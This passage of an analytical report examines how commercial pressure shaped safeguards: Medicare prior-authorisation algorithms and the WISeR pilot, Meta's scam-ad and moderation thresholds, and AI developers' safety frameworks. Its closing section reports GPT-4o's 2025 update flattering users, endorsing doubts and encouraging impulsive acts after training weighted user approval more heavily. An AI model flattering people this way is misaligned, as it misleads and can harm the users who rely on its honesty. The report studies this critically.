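Since 2024, federal rules have allowed a Medicare Advantage insurer to refuse care in a particular post-acute setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, added that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

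The requirement to consider the individual patient is the more valuable part of these rules. Doctors at Cigna already signed every PxDx denial, so a rule that a doctor must decide would have changed little by itself. To find out whether reviewers do more than sign, a regulator would have to check how long they spend on each case, whether they open the file, and how often they disagree with the software. The subcommittee recommended that CMS collect denial rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and act to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers.

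In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) repeated its finding that insurers had looked for ways to deny more post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare and other insurers had said they were reducing the burden of prior authorisation.

### Medicare's trial of payment from savings

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial of it, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

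These companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the result were 10% of the average for a $1,000 procedure, the company would earn $100 by refusing it and nothing by approving it. Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, so their pay does not depend on whether they approve a request.

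CMS added several safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company bears the cost of each new review and earns at most one payment per patient for a given service.
- The company loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.
- CMS audits decisions, and can cut payments or remove a company that performs badly.

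This is a better design than simply paying for denials. Free resubmission is much easier than a formal appeal, and an audit can find mistakes that nobody has challenged. But if a doctor gives up after one refusal, the company keeps its payment unless an auditor picks that case. The clinician's review could also become a formality, since the clinician works for a company that earns more when it refuses. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many unchallenged refusals CMS audits.

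The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that WISeR effectively transfers decisions on these claims to the companies, and that their technology and pay could affect the outcome. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) ruled that CMS should have submitted the scheme to Congress first. GAO assessed possible effects and did not examine whether the companies had wrongly refused care.

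The first months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and published about 1,000 pages in September. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) said in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records showed widespread delays and denials and included reports of patient harm. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that more records, released in October, included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS told the Washington contractor that its "denial patterns" raised questions.

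Two of the companies blamed a rushed start, and most of the letters concern backlogs and missing paperwork. This suggests poor preparation more than greed, although poor preparation is a weaker explanation for the complaint about denial patterns. The letters also show that CMS checked the contractors within weeks and threatened to withhold money from one of them, which is more than the mortgage companies' regulator did. The letters do not show how many patients lost care they needed.

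The first study of WISeR compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the results:

| Fall in use relative to other states | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | About 21% | About 9% |
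| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% |

Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so prior authorisation probably caused the fall. The effect on injections more than halved within months, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted or because the companies cleared their early backlogs. The study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also could not separate the effect of prior authorisation itself from the effects of using AI or paying the companies from savings.

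Use also falls when doctors don't request care because of the extra paperwork. The companies earn nothing from requests that are never made, so their pay cannot be the direct cause. But without a request, there is also no refusal for a clinician to review, a patient to appeal or CMS to audit. If patients are missing necessary care this way, CMS will have to look for the effects on their health.

In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it the month before, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the trial. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

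## Meta's thresholds for scam advertisements and harmful posts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses software to decide which advertisements and posts to remove. Accepting a scammer's advertisement brings Meta money and harms the people who fall for it, just as refusing coverage saved health insurers money and harmed patients. Internal documents show that Meta limited how much revenue its anti-fraud staff could give up. Its motive for loosening the automated checks on ordinary posts in January 2025 is much less clear.

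### Revenue from scams and banned goods

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on a cache of Meta's documents in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

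Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Meta had nevertheless based its targets on the estimate, planning to cut the share from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, although people may also stop reporting if their reports achieve nothing. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

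### Banning at 95% certainty

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. Of 100 advertisers rated at 90%, about 90 would be fraudsters if the estimates were accurate, and Meta would still sell ads to all 100.

If a ban is the only option, a 95% threshold makes sense when one wrongful ban does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. A ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, so Meta had good reason to set the threshold above 50%. But that ratio is hard to defend when one fraudulent advertiser can reach thousands of people. Meta could also have suspended suspected advertisers until they proved who they were, which would have harmed an honest shop much less than a ban.

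In 2024, Meta began charging more to advertisers it suspected of running scams but would not ban. Advertisers bid against each other for space, and Meta treated suspects' bids as lower than they were when choosing the winner. Suppose a suspect bids $10 and an honest shop bids $8. If Meta counts the suspect's bid as $3 lower, the shop wins unless the suspect bids more than $11. As a result, either users see one fewer scam or Meta earns more from showing it.

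Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which is evidence that the bids were not just a way to profit from fraud. But the scammers who take the most from each victim can best afford the higher price.

Meta's treatment of repeat offenders is harder to excuse, because each strike should reduce doubt about whether an advertiser is running scams, however much it spends. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

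### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's limit restricted the safeguard itself, unlike the limits at JPMorgan and Knight Capital, which capped how much risk the business could take.

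Stone said that the $135 million figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It also left room to block more than $135 million of advertisements, because when Meta blocks one, the next bidder usually takes the space. If replacements paid 90% as much, Meta could block $1.35 billion of advertisements before losing $135 million. But it was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements it thought carried the most legal risk, so even on that generous assumption the team could have removed well under half of them.

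The $3.5 billion figure comes from a November 2024 document. According to that document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Another document put the likely penalties at up to $1 billion. The November document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, although Stone denied that this was company policy. Like Ford's calculation about the Pinto, this comparison of revenue with penalties is unusually direct evidence of a commercial trade-off.

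Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more to stop banned advertisements. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on advertising to foreigners on Meta's platforms. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

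Reuters could not establish what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked for. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had wanted all teams to redouble their efforts worldwide. Some of the rebound may also have come from scammers adapting to the team's methods. But in May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies whose accounts carried many of the banned advertisements. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

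Meta also kept showing those agencies' advertisements after its software flagged them, until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Human review here protected the advertisers and left users exposed to the flagged advertisements during the delay, whereas in the insurance cases it was meant to protect patients from the software's mistakes.

### Verifying advertisers

Meta knew that checking every advertiser's identity was an effective safeguard. It estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $8 billion a year at the 2024 level. It chose to introduce universal checks only where the law required them. Google, by contrast, says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

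Taiwan's regulators first asked Meta for checks on financial advertisers. When Meta's response did not satisfy them, they extended the demand to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that scam advertisements about investments fell by 96%, but it had also begun scanning Meta's platforms with its own software and collecting reports from the public. Some of the improvement was offset in other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often. Meta acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm moved to those countries along with the revenue.

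Japan did not go as far. Its regulators had been checking for scams by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. Meta worked out which searches people were using, ran them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Stone pointed out that this also removed the scams from Facebook and Instagram, which is a benefit. But it made the searches a poor measure of how many scams remained, because Meta was deleting the ones that regulators were most likely to find.

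### Lawsuits in the United States

The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026 on behalf of all Californians (Reuters, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the county relies heavily on the internal documents to argue that Meta deliberately capped its enforcement.

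Private claimants have had less success. A federal judge dismissed a case about fraudulent property advertisements in June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million of investment losses because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). The second judge therefore did not decide whether Meta's safeguards were adequate.

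Meta also relies on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. According to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America argues that the law does not give Meta such broad immunity. If courts accept Meta's reading, American victims will have little chance of recovering their losses from the company, and Meta will have less financial reason to prevent those losses.

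### The January 2025 change to moderation

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would remove fewer posts. Its systems, he said, had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to Tech Policy Press. Meta made several changes to its automated checks:

- It narrowed automated detection to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud.
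- For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a post before it acted.
- It raised the confidence that its software needed before removing a post, and in some cases required more than one review.
- It switched off some systems that made too many mistakes while it tried to improve them.

The change mainly affected violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Meta continued to proactively hide bullying from teenagers. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began replacing it with notes written by users.

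User reports are a weaker safeguard than filters because someone has to see the post, object to it and bother to complain. Members of a group that enjoys abusive posts are unlikely to complain.

Meta rewrote its hate speech rules at the same time. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that Meta had dropped a ban on comparing women to household objects. The new rules also allow insulting language in discussions of transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality.

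### Meta's figures

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed, Facebook and Instagram | 7.4 million (early 2024) | 3.4 million (early 2025) |
| Bullying or harassing posts acted on | 7.9 million (early 2024) | 5.1 million (early 2025) |
| Prevalence of bullying on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | 0.07–0.08% (early 2025) |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | About 0.09% (early 2025) |

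The first two rows come from EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* and the others from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Prevalence remained low, and Meta reported little change for most other kinds of violation, but the increase from 0.065% to 0.09% means people saw violent and graphic content nearly 40% more often.

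Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that between one and two removals in every ten may have been wrong. At a million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 daily mistakes. By contrast, Meta would not ban an advertiser if there was more than a 5% chance that the advertiser was honest. Some of the difference is justified, because banning a whole account is harsher than removing a post.

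Meta could halve the number of mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, even if its software became no more accurate. If it removes 1,000 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it then removes 500 posts at the same error rate, it makes 75. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, similarly argued that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. Meta said it had improved some of its software, but the share of removals that were wrong would be a much better test of that than the number.

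The new rules make the other comparisons difficult as well. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 views go to posts that break the old rules, and that the new rules allow four of those ten. If hateful posts of every kind then become 50% more common, 15 views will go to posts that would have broken the old rules, but Meta will count only nine, one fewer than before the change. JPMorgan's new VaR model similarly lowered the reported risk while the portfolio grew. Meta could solve the problem by having reviewers grade a sample of posts from each period under both sets of rules.

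The drop in removals is ambiguous for the same reason. It includes posts that Meta now allows, posts that still break the rules but that nobody reported, and posts that Meta would previously have removed by mistake. Only the unreported violations are clearly a loss of protection.

### Independent measurements

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had criticised the changes from the start, published the most detailed outside study in June 2026. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts, from which the rates follow:

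| Comments | Before | After | Rate per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8, then 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 31, then 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71, then 71 |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | |

The headline finding was that threats had quadrupled, but the total number of comments had also risen to two and a half times its earlier level. Meta had begun recommending more political content, which probably explains much of that growth. As a share of all comments, threats and hate rose by about two thirds, and bullying did not rise. The counts still matter to a politician who receives four times as many threats, but the rates are a better test of whether weaker filters made the comments worse.

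The rates do not settle that either. The second period covered the first months of Donald Trump's new presidency, when people may simply have been angrier. The researchers classified the comments with OpenAI's models, which they estimated were about 79% accurate. Many comments were therefore misclassified, but this alone would produce a rise only if the error rate differed between the periods.

Ynetnews also reports that Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, making up for very little of the drop. Meta questioned CCDH's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. That measure depends on the rules Meta had just changed.

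*More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of more than 5,000 users by three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. According to The Advocate, 72% said they saw more hate aimed at protected groups, but the organisers had recruited people by email and social media. The survey therefore adds little evidence, because people who follow these advocacy groups are more likely to have heard about the change and to be worried by it.

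A comparison between countries, which Meta has the data to make, would be more informative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (March 2025) reported that the new hate rules applied worldwide immediately, while the other major changes affected only American users at first. If abuse grew faster in the United States than elsewhere during those months, the filters would be a more likely cause than the rules.

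### Why Meta loosened the checks

One explanation is that Meta was correcting a real fault. Civil liberties groups had complained for years that automated moderation removed legitimate speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed Meta's admission of mistakes and noted that some had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. FIRE, an American free-speech group, also called the narrower filters and simpler rules promising. Meta's error estimate supports the groups' complaints, and raising a threshold is a natural response to too many wrongful removals.

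Error correction does not explain why Meta relaxed its rules on some subjects in particular. EFF soon criticised the company for applying its new standard selectively, especially by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes the announcement as an attempt to please Trump, who was about to take office and had threatened Zuckerberg. Shelton's *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy* recounts that Trump, when asked whether the changes were a response to his threats, said "probably". Trump had an interest in taking the credit, so his answer is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg was thinking, but the timing and the choice of subjects fit well with an attempt to please him. That motive would be partly commercial, since a hostile government can cost a company a great deal of money.

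The evidence that Meta wanted to save money on moderation is weaker. Filters use computing power, and in 2023 Meta told safety staff to limit how much they used because virtual reality and AI had priority. But the 2025 plan involved extra layers of review and more staff to handle appeals, both of which cost money.

Meta probably had a sound reason to raise some thresholds, and a political reason to raise them when it did and to go further on subjects that mattered to the new administration. Internal documents describe Meta's advertising decisions, but nothing from inside the company shows how its executives weighed these reasons.

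### Advertisers as a check

Commercial pressure can also strengthen moderation, because advertisers do not want their ads to appear beside abuse. Ynetnews attributes the growth of automated moderation between 2017 and 2024 to pressure from regulators and threats of advertiser boycotts.

Twitter's losses show that ignoring advertisers can be expensive. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within days dismissed about half its staff, including many who worked on moderation. Advertising had supplied about 90% of its revenue, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. In November 2023, IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising there after a watchdog group found big brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts and Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

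Musk's own posts also alarmed advertisers, and the whole advertising market was weak in late 2022, so the cuts to moderation were not the only cause of the losses. Musk did not respond to the losses by restoring the old safeguards. In August 2024 the company, by then called X, sued an industry alliance that set standards for where advertisements should appear, and the alliance closed within days.

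Meta was much less exposed. It sells to millions of small businesses, many of which have no good alternative, and its revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025, the year it loosened its checks. Advertisers also protect their own interests, which only sometimes match those of users. In 2022 Meta told its anti-scam staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams risked upsetting advertisers, who have influence that a pensioner cheated by an unknown company does not.

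### What the Digital Services Act kept in place

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must explain removals, offer appeals and let users report illegal content. They must also assess the risks from their services at least once a year, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit.

These duties still applied when Meta changed its policies, and may explain why it introduced most of the changes only in the United States at first. But the law does not require platforms to ban offensive speech that is legal, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Meta could therefore relax its hate speech rules in Europe too, and might lawfully narrow its filters there if it dealt with the resulting risks another way.

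The law has more force against scams, which are illegal. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly or to take effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

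Meta "firmly" rejects the finding. It said it had taken down 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many got through. Tests by outsiders are small but more informative. European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect advertisements to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the companies removed only 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. Poland's cybersecurity team reported 122 fraudulent advertisements to Meta, which decided to leave 106 up, according to a news report on Euronext.

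Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision, and the investigation has already taken more than two and a half years. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion, well above the $7 billion a year it was earning from the riskiest scam advertisements. But the Commission's earlier fines under the law have been far below the maximum, at €120 million for X and €200 million for the online shop Temu, according to PPC Land. Meta would earn back a fine the size of Temu's from those advertisements in about two weeks. The Commission also wants Meta to adopt measures such as advertiser verification, and an order to do so could cost the company far more than a fine of that size.

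## AI developers' own rules for releasing models

European law requires Meta to assess risks and pay for an audit, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly written their own release rules, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each company publishes capability thresholds and commits to particular protections once a model passes them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December.

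*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares AI developers' safety policies. It lists conditions for halting a model's release or development, and provisions for updating the policy. A company may find it very expensive to comply with the halting conditions, and the update provisions allow it to remove them.

### From test result to decision

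OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars. It tracks three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

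The process runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for slower, more thorough tests.
3. If the model is High, staff must show before release that safeguards make the risk sufficiently small. If it is Critical, they must show this during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.
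4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The same executive appoints the advisory group, can reject its advice and can decide without it. Changes to the framework are decided in the same way. The board of directors can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for the executive to overrule the group quietly. But the framework is a soft limit, because the person in charge of the business can override it. Like JPMorgan's model reviewers, the advisory group can identify a problem but cannot hold up a release.

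Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it stop a release.

Some competitors object to AI developers setting their own release rules. Mistral, a French developer that lets customers download and modify its models, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that it was risky to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Although Mistral has an obvious interest in making this argument, since a developer cannot easily enforce safeguards on a model that customers can modify, it is right that a handful of companies make these decisions.

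### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower on a four-step scale. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scale with the High and Critical thresholds and added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must meet three conditions:

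- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This is somewhat convincing, because if anyone can get dangerous biological advice from another company's model, blocking it in ChatGPT mainly inconveniences legitimate biologists.

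The conditions are weaker than they look, because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the first, and the third only requires it to be more protective than the least careful competitor. If a rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent that, and a company can easily conclude that it adds little to an existing danger. If five companies each reached this conclusion, together they could make it much easier to get help with dangerous requests.

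The requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge invoking the clause is more useful, since outsiders would at least learn of it. But the advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and it is unclear whether the three conditions apply to those decisions.

Barkett and colleagues proposed testing for policy changes that follow competitors' moves, and OpenAI's clause makes such a move an official reason for a change. The clause does not mention revenue, so the idea that OpenAI wanted to protect its market share is an inference.

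### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. In the 2023 text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

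| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic may pause |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Anthropic must have them, but might lower the requirement if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | Anthropic plans some alone and recommends others to the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Requirements for training and release | Public goals that do not bind the company |
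| Reports on risk | One early version, in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. To support the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

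Anthropic was more direct about competition when it spoke to journalists. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition is a documented reason for the change, but it is less clear whether Anthropic was worried about its revenue or about a less careful company taking the lead.

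The second worry is reasonable. If the most careful developer stops for a year and the others continue, dangerous capabilities will arrive anyway, perhaps with weaker protections. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and could use the same argument against any safeguard that delays a release. Fannie Mae's managers faced a similar choice over lending standards in 2005. In 2023, Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to be safer. Anthropic says this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment makes it easier for those companies to drop theirs.

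### Thresholds that were badly drawn

Anthropic needed to revise some of its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. A laboratory trial would be better evidence, but Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time such a trial ended.

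Another threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years" of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. These differ because progress also depends on computing power, and twice as much work from researchers may produce less than twice as much progress. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. It said the change was not significant, but doubling the rate of progress is probably the harder test to meet, so a model could do more before it triggered further protections.

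Earlier revisions also fixed some problems and loosened some rules. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also disclosed that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

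In May 2025, just before applying its stricter security standard, ASL-3, for the first time, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The change is hard to assess. Admitting that a company cannot stop such people may be more honest than promising that it can, but the change also made the standard easier to meet, and no published internal document shows whether the launch schedule influenced the decision.

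Ambiguity can justify rewriting a threshold, but it is a poor reason to remove the consequence of crossing it, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous. Anthropic says it did this when it added safeguards in doubtful cases. The vagueness of the thresholds therefore explains the 2026 rewording much better than it explains the removal of the pause, which seems to have depended mainly on competition and the lack of regulation.

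### The critics and the public offering

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The original policy allowed for revisions, and Anthropic says it made this one before its models reached the higher levels, whereas JPMorgan changed its risk measure while over its limit. But Anthropic was getting close. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A promise to pause offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when a pause becomes likely.

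In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote that staff there understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Both statements could be true, because a company can be more careful than its competitors but less careful than it promised to be.

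On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a broader criticism of Anthropic, a signed statement called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

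The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges is well supported. "Quietly" unfairly describes the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, though it fits the footnote about insiders somewhat better. The statement is three sentences long and presents no new evidence.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes the unusual range of signatories, who include Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Their agreement about Anthropic is striking because they disagree about how quickly to build AI. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded the rival developer xAI and now runs another AI company.

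The organisers timed the statement for the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Shareholders may now press Anthropic to release models faster. But the company dropped its commitment nine months before the sale, and nothing published so far shows that it did so in preparation.

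### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

Frameworks for severe harm do not cover most of what can go wrong with a chatbot, so companies also rely on ordinary checks before each launch. In April 2025 these checks failed to stop an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

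OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user:

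| Score | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 4 | 9 |
| Combined, if approval counts for 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Combined, if approval counts for 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Neither signal has changed, but the greater weight on approval makes flattery the better strategy.

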